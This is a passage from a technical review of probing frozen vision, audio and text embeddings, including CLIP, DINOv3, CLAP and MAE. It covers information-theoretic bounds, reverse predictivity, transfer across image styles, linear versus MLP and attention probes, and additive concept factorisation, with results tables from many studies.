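where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. No probe can have an expected cross-entropy below $H(T\mid R)$, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the best probe gives the tightest one. For a balanced yes-or-no property, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. If a linear probe reaches a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits and an MLP probe reaches 0.1, the embedding contains at least 0.9 bits about the property, and the linear probe merely underestimated it. Pimentel and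 colleagues also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language.

They conclude that a language model's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence, because the model gives practically every sentence its own set of vectors and one can in principle recover the sentence from them. The same would be true of an image encoder that never gives two pictures the same embedding. Mutual information then can't distinguish a good encoder from the raw bytes of the image file.

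Pimentel and colleagues found that even strong probes don't reach this theoretical amount. They compared the language model BERT with fixed word vectors, which ignore context and so can't contain more information than BERT's. For each estimate they trained 50 MLP probes and kept the best. They extracted more information about parts of speech from BERT than from the fixed vectors in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish the estimate for BERT was 4.2% lower. With limited training data, the probes failed to find information that must have been in BERT's vectors. They conclude that researchers should try to define how *easily* a probe can extract a property.

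*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers such a definition. One first chooses a family $\mathcal V$ of permitted predictors, and the usable information is

$$
I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X),
$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach from $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ is the lowest it can reach without seeing $X$. If the family contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear ones, a linear probe estimates it directly, and processing can increase it, as when an encoder turns bytes into an embedding. The choice of family should depend on what will read the vectors. CLIP compares its embeddings with captions by a dot product, so linear predictors are the natural choice there. *Pareto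 Probing* (2020) avoids choosing by plotting the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity, so that readers can see how much each gain costs.

Success with a more flexible probe, though, is weaker evidence of what the encoder has computed. An MLP probe can separate red cubes and blue balls from red balls and blue cubes on any embedding with readable colors and shapes, even if the encoder has never combined the two properties, because the probe can combine them itself. A linear probe can't, so its success would show that the combination is already in the embedding. When a probe fails, a flexible probe's failure is stronger evidence that the information is missing.

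A language model trained on the board game Othello is a real example. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes on its internal vectors distinguished black from white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy, but the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99%. A piece's color depends on whose piece it is and whose turn it is, in the same either-or pattern as the cubes and balls. A non-linear probe could compute color from those two facts, so its success would not have shown which property the model tracks.

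### Why random features can pass

A wide enough embedding makes even a linear probe too permissive. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, start from a classical result about random features. A random feature is a function of the input with parameters that nobody trained, such as the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of pixels. Write $\psi_\omega(x)$ for the feature with parameters $\omega$, and suppose that the property $z$ is some weighted average over all possible features:

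$$
z(x)=\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\big].
$$

If we draw $d$ features at random, a linear readout that gives feature $i$ the weight $\beta(\omega_i)/d$ computes a sample average, which approaches the true average as $d$ grows. Its expected squared error is at most $K^2R^2/d$, where $K$ bounds the size of the features and $R$ measures how complicated the property is in terms of them. Quadrupling the number of features halves the typical error. With enough features, a linear probe can read almost any reasonably smooth property from an untrained network. But 512 or 768 features may not be enough, because $R$ could be enormous for a property such as "contains a dog".

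Kutluozen and colleagues contrast this with what they call a *linear world model*. An encoder $f$ is a linear world model of a chosen set of factors if

$$
f(x)=W\tilde z(x)+\mu+\varepsilon(x),
$$

where $\tilde z$ contains the factors, rescaled to be uncorrelated and have unit variance, $\mu$ is a constant vector, and the remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the factors and has little variance compared with $W\tilde z$. The embedding as a whole is then close to a linear image of the factors. This asks for much more than a linear readout. Suppose that 12 factors occupy the first 12 of 768 coordinates, that all coordinates have the same variance, and that the other 756 are uncorrelated with the factors. A linear probe recovers every factor exactly, yet together they account for 12/768 of the variance, or 1.6%.

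### Testing the embedding as well as the probe

The first of their three tests, *reverse predictivity*, turns the probe around. It predicts the embedding from the factors by linear regression and measures the share of variance explained:

$$
R^2_{\text{rev}}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-\hat f(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f\|^2}.
$$

Here $\hat f(z)$ is the best linear prediction. In the example with 768 coordinates, ordinary $R^2$ is 1 and reverse $R^2$ is 0.016.

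A low value may simply reflect a small number of factors. A linear map can turn $r$ independent factors into at most $r$ directions, so they can't explain more variance than the embedding's $r$ strongest principal components contain. With $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ for the variances along the principal components, the ceiling is

$$
C_r=\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_r}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d}.
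$$

Dividing reverse $R^2$ by $C_r$ gives the fraction of the attainable share of variance that the factors explain, which makes it possible to compare encoders whose variance is spread over different numbers of directions.

*Spectral concentration* measures whether the factors lie along the directions in which the embedding varies most. It takes the top $r$ principal components, rescales each to the same variance, and averages the fraction of each component's variance that a linear function of the factors explains. In the remaining test, transfer, the probe is trained on pictures in one visual style and applied to pictures in another.

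Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on a problem with a known answer. They drew points from a square, passed the two coordinates through 256 fixed random cosines, and fed the result into a small neural network. When the network's weights were random, a linear probe could recover the coordinates almost perfectly once the network had about 100 units, but reverse $R^2$ levelled off at about 0.2. Training a network of 1,024 units to output the coordinates raised reverse $R^2$ to 0.78, and adding a penalty on large weights raised it to 0.99, although ordinary $R^2$ was 1.000 in both cases. Reading a factor from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so the penalty favors representing the factors along the network's highest-variance directions.

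The other two tests separated the networks less clearly at this size. The random network reached 0.71 on spectral concentration, and a probe trained on it in the middle of the square still had an $R^2$ of 0.89 on the outer part. A probe can therefore transfer well over a modest distance even when the network is untrained.

### DINOv3 and CLIP

To test real encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Each scene is drawn in both an underwater and a Wild West style, with the same layout. The factors are the 12 numbers that give the figures' positions. They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The table gives their results for DINOv3-B/16, which Meta trained on images without captions, and for CLIP-B/16. The random versions have the same architecture but untrained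 weights.

| | DINOv3, trained | DINOv3, random | CLIP, trained | CLIP, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SVG-World** | | | | |
| Linear probe, $R^2$ | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Reverse $R^2$ | 0.188 | 0.023 | 0.174 | 0.020 |
| Share of ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Correlation across styles | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| **CelebA** | | | | |
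| Linear probe, $R^2$ | 0.391 | 0.069 | 0.411 | 0.115 |
| Reverse $R^2$ | 0.170 | 0.067 | 0.192 | 0.106 |
| Share of ceiling | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.153 | 0.018 | 0.155 | 0.028 |

The CLIP figures for SVG-World describe the 768 coordinates before the final matrix, and those for CelebA describe the embedding that CLIP compares with text.

On SVG-World, training multiplies reverse $R^2$ by about eight in both models, a much larger change than in the ordinary probe scores. But even after training, the positions account for less than a third of the variance they could. Larger models don't have higher reverse $R^2$. From the small to the large version of DINOv3, it falls from 0.257 to 0.169, while the ordinary probe's $R^2$ rises from 0.855 to 0.914.

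The two models differ most in transfer. When a DINOv3 probe trained on one style is applied to the other, its predictions correlate with the true positions at 0.46, against 0.10 for random weights. For CLIP, the figures are 0.34 and 0.31, so its training appears to add almost nothing to transfer, although the comparison uses a single set of random weights. The correlations also overstate how well the probes transfer, because they ignore errors of scale. When Kutluozen and colleagues applied DINOv3's probes to the other style without rescaling the output, $R^2$ fell to −58.8, far worse than always guessing the average.

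Probes on random features should be tuned as carefully as probes on trained ones. With a fixed penalty on the probe's weights, random DINOv3 had an $R^2$ of only 0.33 on SVG-World. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation doubled this to 0.66, because random features vary much less and a fixed penalty suppresses them more. The CelebA probes used a fixed penalty, so the table may understate how well a linear probe can do on random features.

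Raw pixels are an even simpler baseline. A linear regression on SVG-World's pixels, reduced to 32 by 32, recovered the positions with an $R^2$ of 0.995, better than either trained encoder. The pixels also reached 0.42 of their ceiling in reverse predictivity, again more than DINOv3 or CLIP. On 3D Shapes, a benchmark of single objects in plain rooms, CLIP with random weights had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.90, compared with 0.15 for the trained model. Kutluozen and colleagues explain that a few factors account for most of the pixel variation in such simple pictures, and that the output of a random encoder that stays close to its input keeps this property. High scores therefore don't establish that an encoder has learned anything.

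Low scores need interpretation too, because the unexplained variance can come from two very different sources. Let $z$ and $u$ be unrelated factors, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and compare the embeddings

- $(z,\ 3u)$
- $(z,\ 6z^2)$

In both embeddings, the first coordinate gives $z$ exactly, and $z$ linearly explains about 10% of the variance. In the first, raising $z$ by one always adds (1, 0), so $z$ is linearly represented in the full sense. In the second, going from −1 to 0 adds (1, −6) and going from 0 to 1 adds (1, 6), so $z$ has no fixed direction. Reverse predictivity doesn't distinguish these cases. On CelebA, the 40 attributes leave out most of what varies between photographs, such as background and lighting, so CLIP's score of 0.192 is hardly evidence of curvature. On SVG-World, only the people's positions, skin color and facing direction vary, so more of the unexplained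 variance probably comes from curved responses to position.

Kutluozen and colleagues state that a low score rules out only a linear world model of the chosen factors. A factor that the encoder records faithfully along a curve will score low, and so will one with a straight direction but little variance. The second case matters particularly for CLIP, because its temperature factor magnifies small differences in cosine, so a direction with little variance can still have a large effect on the output. They do not expect general-purpose encoders to be linear world models, since such encoders benefit from representing far more than any one list of factors. They recommend reporting their tests beside probe accuracy, and note that a probe can also miss features that a model stores linearly but in superposition.

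### The same property in unfamiliar pictures

A probe that has found a general property should also work on pictures that look quite different from its training images. Whether two objects are the same or different is a demanding test, because the answer doesn't depend on what either object looks like. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) made four sets of images using random squiggles, handwritten characters, colored and textured shapes, and photographed objects. Each image showed two objects on a white background. They trained linear probes on frozen CLIP vectors with 6,400 images per set, far too many for a probe to fit by luck, and tested them on objects not seen in training.

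| Training set | Squiggles | Characters | Shapes | Photographed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | **81.9%** | 51.1% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
| Characters | 50.0% | **94.4%** | 53.1% | 58.5% |
| Shapes | 50.0% | 50.0% | **99.9%** | 90.4% |
| Photographed objects | 50.0% | 50.1% | 70.6% | **100%** |

These figures are for CLIP's ViT-B/16, and guessing would give 50%. By the usual standard, "same" is linearly decodable in every set. But only the probes for shapes and photographed objects transferred to each other, probably because both sets have color and texture to compare. The failure to transfer between squiggles and characters is more surprising, since both require comparing outlines. Tartaglini and colleagues infer that the probes relied on some other signal. For CLIP's ResNet-50, the probes scored between 62% and 86% on their own sets and at chance on almost all the others.

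The vision network can compute the general relation. When Tartaglini and colleagues retrained all of the ViT's weights on squiggles, it scored between 96.7% and 99.1% on the other three sets. This doesn't show that the original embedding already contained a general "same" direction, because retraining changed the encoder.

A probe can score 50% on a new set of images even when its direction does transfer. If all the new embeddings are shifted to one side of the hyperplane, the probe gives every image the same answer, even if it still ranks them correctly. This happened with some of the retrained models. One trained on shapes was right on only 55.4% of the character images, but its AUC was 0.91, so it ranked most pairs of images correctly. Tartaglini and colleagues report only accuracy for the frozen probes, so the directions those probes found may transfer better than the table suggests.

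Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, examined the number directions themselves. They used pictures of two and three things in four *regimes*: handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots. Within each regime, they paired every "two" with a "three" so that the total distance between paired embeddings was as small as possible. These pairs stand in for pictures that differ only in number. The average difference between paired embeddings is the regime's direction from two to three, and its cosine with the individual differences measures how consistent that direction is. When they compared the direction with a pair from the same regime, they left that pair out of the average.

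Sonthalia and colleagues found that, across 46 vision encoders, every regime had a direction from two to three that was more consistent than chance. When they applied the direction from one regime to another, only 46.9% of the tests beat chance. They call this pattern *fragmented linearity*. The model has one direction for "one more finger" and another for "the next digit", and the two have little in common.

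All 12 transfers between regimes succeeded in CLIP, whereas 8 of the 12 were indistinguishable from chance in a Vision Transformer trained on category labels. A likely reason is that captions, unlike category labels, use the word "three" for both fingers and spheres, although the study doesn't test this. CLIP's common direction is still weak. Its cosines were between 0.51 and 0.74 within regimes but only between 0.08 and 0.29 across them, and even a cosine of 0.29 corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees. Imperfect pairs lower the cosines both within and across regimes, so they explain some of the low values but not the gap between the two ranges.

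Other concepts transferred more easily. The change from dog to horse passed 99.3% of the tests between styles such as photographs and sketches, and the change from young to old passed 94.6% between faces and hands. The change from dry to wet passed only 18.3%. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that a concept transfers when its visual sign stays the same, as wrinkles do on faces and hands. Three raised fingers and a handwritten 3 share no such sign.

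They also used the directions as probes, classifying pictures in one regime with the direction from another. Models with better-aligned number directions tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.77. To correct for shifted embeddings, they placed the boundary at the average of pictures from the new regime, five for each number. So even a direction that transfers may need some labelled pictures from the new regime before it can classify.

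## How much information linear probes miss

A linear probe can fail on a property that the encoder has recorded. To find out how often this happens, researchers train a non-linear probe on the same frozen vectors and compare the scores. A low linear score can have three different causes:

- The information is absent. The encoder never extracted the property or has discarded it, and no probe can bring it back.
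- The information is in other vectors. A Vision Transformer computes a vector for each patch of an image, and a text encoder computes one for each word or piece of a word. These may contain details that the embedding of the whole input has lost.
- The code is non-linear. The embedding contains the property, but in a pattern that no hyperplane can separate, as with the red cubes and blue balls.

A linear probe can miss information because the embedding encodes it non-linearly or because it is in other vectors. Only the first is a limitation specific to linear probes, and an MLP probe on the same embedding can find that information. Finding information in other vectors requires a probe that reads those vectors.

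### Ordering photographs along a line

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, asked whether a single direction can sort photographs by a property that comes in degrees, such as age. They call an encoder $f$ *rankable* for a property $A$ if there is a direction $v$ such that

$$
A(x_1)\ge A(x_2)\quad\text{implies}\quad v\cdot f(x_1)\ge v\cdot f(x_2)
$$

for all pairs of images in a dataset. Real embeddings only approximate this, so they fitted $v$ by linear regression and measured Spearman's rank correlation on test images. It is 1 if the order is perfect, around 0 if it is random, and −1 if it is reversed.

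The study covers seven encoders: three versions of CLIP, DINOv2 (a predecessor of DINOv3), and three other networks trained on images alone. On each of nine datasets, Sonthalia and colleagues compared a linear axis on an encoder with random weights, a linear axis on the trained encoder, a two-layer MLP on the same frozen embeddings, and full fine-tuning, which retrains the encoder for the task. The head angles come from one dataset of people moving their heads in front of a camera. Pitch is nodding, yaw is turning left or right, and roll is tilting towards a shoulder. The table gives averages over the seven encoders.

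| Property (dataset) | Random encoder, linear | Trained, linear | Trained, MLP | Gain from MLP | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (UTKFace) | 0.199 | 0.766 | 0.776 | +0.010 | 0.799 |
| Age (Adience) | 0.266 | 0.861 | 0.878 | +0.017 | 0.910 |
| Crowd size (UCF-QNRF) | 0.220 | 0.843 | 0.854 | +0.011 | 0.886 |
| Crowd size (ShanghaiTech A) | 0.120 | 0.734 | 0.749 | +0.015 | 0.689 |
| Crowd size (ShanghaiTech B) | 0.135 | 0.869 | 0.887 | +0.018 | 0.840 |
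| Pitch | 0.405 | 0.803 | 0.811 | +0.008 | 0.975 |
| Yaw | 0.078 | 0.434 | 0.597 | +0.163 | 0.967 |
| Roll | 0.151 | 0.218 | 0.326 | +0.108 | 0.859 |
| Aesthetic rating (AVA) | 0.156 | 0.653 | 0.692 | +0.039 | 0.693 |
| Aesthetic rating (KonIQ-10k) | 0.435 | 0.761 | 0.793 | +0.032 | 0.901 |
| Decade of the photograph | 0.324 | 0.680 | 0.688 | +0.008 | 0.722 |

Except for yaw and roll, the MLP improves on the linear axis by 0.008 to 0.039. The linear axis achieves 98% of the MLP's improvement over a random encoder for age on UTKFace, 69% for yaw, and only 38% for roll.

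The gap between the linear axis and the MLP suggests non-linear coding, since both use the same vectors. The gap between the MLP and the fine-tuned encoder suggests that the frozen embedding lacks some information about the angle of the head, since fine-tuning shows that the photographs contain this information and that the architecture can extract it. The MLP closes less than a third of the distance between the linear axis and the fine-tuned encoder for yaw, and about a sixth for roll. Most of what the linear probe misses about these angles is therefore missing from the embedding, or at least not recoverable by a small MLP.

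CLIP's own results depend heavily on the version:

| Encoder | Yaw: linear | Yaw: MLP | Yaw: fine-tuned | Roll: linear | Roll: MLP | Roll: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-L | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

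A linear probe recovers little information about which way a head is turned from the embedding of CLIP's ResNet-50, but an MLP recovers a good deal. On the ViT-B/32, the MLP recovers no more than the linear probe. For age, the gap is small in all three versions of CLIP, with linear axes scoring 0.81 or 0.82 on UTKFace and MLPs 0.83 or 0.84.

Linear probes rank pitch well from CLIP embeddings, scoring 0.86 to 0.92. Sonthalia and colleagues suspect that an encoder ranks a property well if that property varied a lot in its training data. Captions offer another explanation. A head turned 40 degrees to the left looks much like the mirror image of one turned 40 degrees to the right, and almost any caption that fits one fits the other. The same is true of heads tilted towards opposite shoulders, but a head looking up isn't the mirror image of one looking down. As shown earlier, the contrastive loss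 does little to separate images that fit the same captions. An embedding could even record how far a head is turned but not in which direction, and then neither probe could put the signed angles in order.

Results for directions made from text are consistent with the second explanation. Sonthalia and colleagues made each direction by subtracting the embeddings of two prompts that describe opposite extremes, and tried 100 pairs for each property. Averaged over the CLIP models, the best direction scored 0.617 for pitch but only 0.060 for yaw and −0.010 for roll. Text directions did worse than a fitted axis even on properties that captions do mention, scoring 0.782 against 0.917 for age on Adience and 0.449 against 0.790 for the decade of a photograph.

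### How firm the upper bounds are

Sonthalia and colleagues call the MLP and fine-tuning scores upper bounds, but some of them fall below the linear score. An MLP can compute anything a linear probe can, so a lower test score must come from how it was fitted. On head pitch, the MLP raises DINOv2's score from 0.716 to 0.986 but lowers that of an image-only ViT-B/32 from 0.673 to 0.505. These changes largely cancel in the average, which rises by 0.008. The head-angle data come from 24 videos, six of them reserved for testing, so the thousands of training frames show very few people, and a flexible probe can easily learn their peculiarities. Fine-tuning has a similar problem on the crowd photographs of ShanghaiTech A, where it had only 300 training images and scored below the linear axis.

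Rank correlation is also a lenient measure because it ignores the spacing between values. On CLIP's ConvNeXt embeddings, the linear axis orders the UCF-QNRF crowds with a correlation of 0.86, but its estimates are off by 246 people on average, and the MLP's by 248. A specialised counting system built on CLIP is off by an average of 80. The embedding evidently separates large crowds from small ones but doesn't contain anything close to a count, at least in a form that the MLP could use.

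Finding a rough axis takes little data. On Adience, the difference between the embeddings of one very young and one very old face gives a correlation with age of about 0.75. Moving an axis to another dataset lowers the correlation more than using so little data does. The Adience age axis orders the UTKFace portraits with a correlation of 0.68, and the UTKFace axis reaches 0.55 on Adience, where an axis fitted to that dataset reaches 0.91. The two axes are 69 degrees apart. Sonthalia and colleagues see signs of a universal age axis in these results, but moderate correlations can also arise between unrelated properties. Their axis for aesthetic ratings on AVA has a correlation of 0.45 with the other set of aesthetic ratings and 0.49 with crowd size in ShanghaiTech B.

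### A curved code or a poor fit

*Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho, 2026) trained linear, MLP and kernel probes on the 512-dimensional embeddings of CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP that matches sounds with text. On recordings of speech, the MLP did only slightly better than the linear probe, raising $R^2$ from 0.92 to 0.94 for reverberation and from 0.92 to 0.95 for loudness.

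The exception was the spectral centroid, the average of a sound's frequencies weighted by their strength. For filtered white noise, the MLP reached an $R^2$ of 0.98, while the linear probe's was below −1, far worse than always guessing the mean centroid. Martel and colleagues conclude that the centroid generally lies on a curved surface that no linear projection can recover.

Their own data give strong reason to doubt this. When they expressed the same centroid $f$ in semitones, as $12\log_2(f/440)$, the linear probe's $R^2$ on the white noise was 0.97. The conversion between hertz and semitones is not nearly curved enough to explain the difference. If the centroids are spread evenly between 500 and 5,000 Hz, the range from which Martel and colleagues drew their targets, the best straight-line prediction of hertz from semitones has an $R^2$ of about 0.93. A linear probe that predicts semitones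 so well should therefore predict hertz nearly as well.

The training procedure is a more likely explanation for the gap between the linear probe and the MLP. Martel and colleagues fitted the linear probe by gradient descent, with an optimiser that changes each weight by roughly 0.001 per step. Training on the white noise runs for about 31,000 steps, so a weight can move by about 31 in total, while the predictions must reach thousands of hertz. The probe's $R^2$ fell below −1 on the three smallest datasets, which allow the fewest steps, and stayed above −1 on the two largest. The MLP can reach large outputs in fewer steps because it multiplies two layers of weights. Solving the linear regression exactly, which is easy with 513 parameters, would show how much of the gap remains when the number of training steps doesn't limit the probe.

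In the same study, some probes fail because the model has discarded the information. Three other audio models, Wav2Vec2, WavLM-Large and MERT, remove differences in overall volume at or near the start of processing. On recordings of speech at different volumes, the linear, MLP and kernel probes for loudness all had an $R^2$ of about zero or less on these models.

### Information left in the patches

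Masked autoencoders were an early reason to distrust linear probes. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, without captions or labels. It performs very well after fine-tuning but poorly under a linear probe. *Masked Image Modeling with Denoising Contrast* (2022) describes the resulting features as "strong but non-linear" and calls linear probing inapplicable to them.

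A recent comparison of training objectives seems to support this, though the evidence is suggestive at best. *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (Hackett, Thudumu et al., 2026) used four frozen encoders of the same size to grade photographs of emeralds by their visible flaws. With MAE, AUC rose from 0.636 for logistic regression to 0.713 for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. With SigLIP2, a contrastive image–text model, it fell from 0.735 to 0.706. But there were only 37 emeralds, and XGBoost scored 0.689 on random vectors unrelated to the images. A random forest, which also uses decision trees, scored only 0.603 on MAE, less than logistic regression.

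Experiments with attention-based probes point to a different cause. Such a probe reads the vectors $h_1,\dots,h_n$ of all the patches and learns which of them to combine. In the version that *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) proposes, each of several learned query vectors $u_j$ assigns the patches the weights

$$
a_{ji}=\frac{e^{u_j\cdot h_i}}{\sum_k e^{u_j\cdot h_k}},
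\qquad
y_j=V_j\sum_i a_{ji}h_i,
$$

where $V_j$ is a learned matrix. A linear classifier then reads the vectors $y_j$ side by side. The probe is non-linear because the weights depend on the image, but once they are fixed, everything else is linear.

To see why this helps, suppose an image has 196 patches and a small bird covers four of them. One coordinate is 1 in those four patches and 0 elsewhere, so a linear probe could detect the bird in any of them. Averaged over all patches, the coordinate is only 0.02, and variation in the background can easily hide it. If a query scores the bird's patches 5 points higher than the others, they get 76% of the total weight, and the coordinate's weighted average rises to 0.76.

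On ImageNet, with 32 queries, the gains in accuracy were:

| Encoder | Linear probe | Attention-based probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 82.3% | 83.4% | 1.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 84.1% | 86.1% | 2.0 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 | 85.2% | 87.0% | 1.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 85.2% | 85.6% | 0.4 |
| MAE ViT-B/16 | 67.7% | 75.6% | 7.9 |
| MAE ViT-L/16 | 76.0% | 79.3% | 3.3 |

For the smaller MAE model, attention closes about half of the gap to full fine-tuning, which reaches 83.6% under somewhat different conditions. Much of what looked like non-linear coding was therefore information spread across the patches. *Beyond [cls]* (2024) helps explain this spread by showing that MAE's patches draw more on their own content, and exchange less information across the image, than those of models trained to give two views of a picture similar vectors. Unlike CLIP's, MAE's training objective doesn't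 require any single vector to summarise the picture.

The table probably overstates how much the CLIP and SigLIP embeddings miss. The linear baseline for SigLIP averages the patches, but SigLIP forms its own embedding with an attention layer, which should already capture some of the gain. CLIP's linear probe has about 0.8 million parameters for 1,000 categories, which is consistent with reading the 768 coordinates after the final matrix. That matrix can remove useful detail, as Uesaka and colleagues found, so some of CLIP's gain may come from reading an earlier layer.

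The ImageNet task is also to identify the main object in a picture, which captions usually mention. Attention-based probes might gain more on small objects or background details, where averaging over patches loses the most information.

### A relation lost between the word and the caption

Text encoders can lose information in the same way. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, traced spatial relations through the text encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32. They built captions of up to five short sentences, such as "A cup is on a table", and trained a probe to name one of 16 relations. They then changed a single relation in each test caption, for example from "on" to "beneath", and measured how often the probe named the new one. They subtracted 1/16, the accuracy expected from guessing, so the highest possible score is 0.938.

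The probe's input is the vector at the token that marks the end of the caption. CLIP computes its text embedding from this vector in the last layer, so the vector acts as a summary of the caption. The table compares a linear probe with an MLP at several layers. It also includes scores for word counts, which don't require a neural encoder.

| Input to the probe | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
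| Layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| Layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.177 |
| Layer 6 | 0.107 | 0.165 |
| Layer 8 | 0.070 | 0.111 |
| Layer 10 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| Layer 12 (last) | 0.066 | 0.086 |
| Word counts | 0.359 | 0.218 |

At layer 2, the MLP's score is almost five times the linear probe's, so the early summary vector contains relations in a non-linear form. This advantage is gone by layer 10, and at the last layer the MLP scores only 0.02 higher. Both probes score much higher on color words, with 0.292 for the linear probe and 0.319 for the MLP at the last layer.

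The relation missing from the summary vector is still in the encoder. In the last layer, a linear probe on the vectors at the relation word scores 0.930, averaged over five ways of splitting the data, compared with 0.070 for the summary vector. Averaging the vectors of all the words gives only 0.093. The high score shows that the encoder still identifies the relation word at that word's position, but not that it represents which thing stands in that relation to which, known as binding.

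Long captions make the loss look worse than it is. A five-sentence caption can contain several relations, and the probe cannot identify which one the researchers edited. Plain word counts do poorly for the same reason. When the caption is cut to only the edited sentence, word counts get the maximum score of 0.938 and CLIP's summary vector gets 0.487. CLIP thus retains about half of the available signal in a single sentence, and almost all of it for colors.

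The MLP's failure at the last layer doesn't quite prove that the relation is absent from the summary vector. The same MLP did worse than the linear probe on word counts, even though that information is certainly present. It was trained on about 1,200 captions, and more might have helped on both tasks. The results do show that an ordinary MLP with this much data could not recover the relation that the linear probe missed.

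### When a non-linear probe changes the conclusion

In several other settings, the choice of probe makes almost no difference. *MedProb* (2026) studies what vision-language models represent when they answer questions about medical images. On the internal vectors of two such models, replacing logistic regression with an MLP changed average accuracy from 81.4% to 81.6% in one and from 81.3% to 80.9% in the other. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) compares probes that use frozen CLIP features to distinguish altered photographs from the originals. A kernel probe beat the linear one by at most 0.02 in any part of the data.

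Non-linear probes may be more accurate than linear ones without changing a study's conclusions. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave language models and vision-language models written descriptions of someone turning around in a room. They then probed the models' internal states for the direction the person ended up facing. In preliminary experiments, MLP probes were more accurate than linear ones. But with both kinds of probe, accuracy was higher for the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B than for the language model LLaMA2-7B, and Qwen's accuracy rose up to layer 20 and fell afterwards. Yang and colleagues therefore kept the linear probes. That choice is reasonable for comparing models or layers, as long as the non-linear probe improves accuracy by similar amounts for all of them, but it would be a poor one for estimating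 how much information a model's internal states contain.

The benefit of using an MLP probe instead of a linear one can also vary between datasets for the same encoder. *Can phenotypic activity be predicted without experimental readouts?* (Cropsal and Mercado, 2026) tested CLOOME and CellCLIP, two contrastive models that match drug-like molecules with microscope images of the cells treated with them. The probes used a molecule's embedding to predict whether the molecule would visibly change cells without reducing their number. On two collections of molecules, MLP probes scored about the same as linear ones. On a third, switching from linear to MLP probes raised the AUC from 0.549 to 0.607 for CLOOME and from 0.581 to 0.610 for CellCLIP.

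The MLP probe's gain may come from its own capacity rather than from CLOOME's contrastive training having stored this information in a non-linear form. Cropsal and Mercado also trained an MLP of the same design directly on the chemical fingerprints that CLOOME takes as input, and it scored 0.606. The MLP probe on CLOOME's embedding therefore recovered no more than an MLP could learn without the contrastive training.

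## Whether concepts combine by addition

A probe score measures how well a probe can recover a single property from an embedding. It doesn't measure how the embedding of a red cube relates to those of a red ball and a blue cube. If the embedding of a colored object is the sum of one vector for its color and one for its shape, 20 vectors are enough to produce the embeddings of all 100 combinations of 10 colors and 10 shapes. The embedding of a purple cone would be the sum of the purple and cone vectors, even if no training picture showed one.

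### One vector per concept value

Suppose that $k$ concepts describe each picture, and write $c_i$ for the value of concept $i$, such as "red" for color. The embeddings have an *additive factorisation* if

$$
x(c_1,\dots,c_k)=u_0+u_{1,c_1}+\dots+u_{k,c_k}
$$

for every combination of values. Here $u_0$ is the average embedding, and the vectors for the values of any one concept add up to zero. Without this last condition, one could add the same vector to every color and subtract it from every shape, and the sums would stay the same. In an additive embedding, changing blue to red causes the same shift for every shape, so the two cubes and the two balls lie at the corners of a parallelogram.

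If embeddings are exactly additive and the data contain every combination of concepts equally often, the vector for "red" is the average embedding of all red objects minus the average of all embeddings, because the vectors for the other concepts cancel. Real embeddings are only approximately additive, but Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) proved in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* that the same averages give the additive approximation with the smallest squared error.

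For example, take a blue cube at (0, 0), a red cube at (1, 0), a blue ball at (0, 1) and a red ball at (3, 1). The overall average is (1, 0.5), the vector for "red" is (1, 0) and the vector for "cube" is (−0.5, −0.5). Adding all three puts the red cube at (1.5, 0) instead of (1, 0). The approximation explains 86% of the variance. Its first coordinate is off by 0.5 for every object, too low for the blue cube and the red ball and too high for the red cube and the blue ball.

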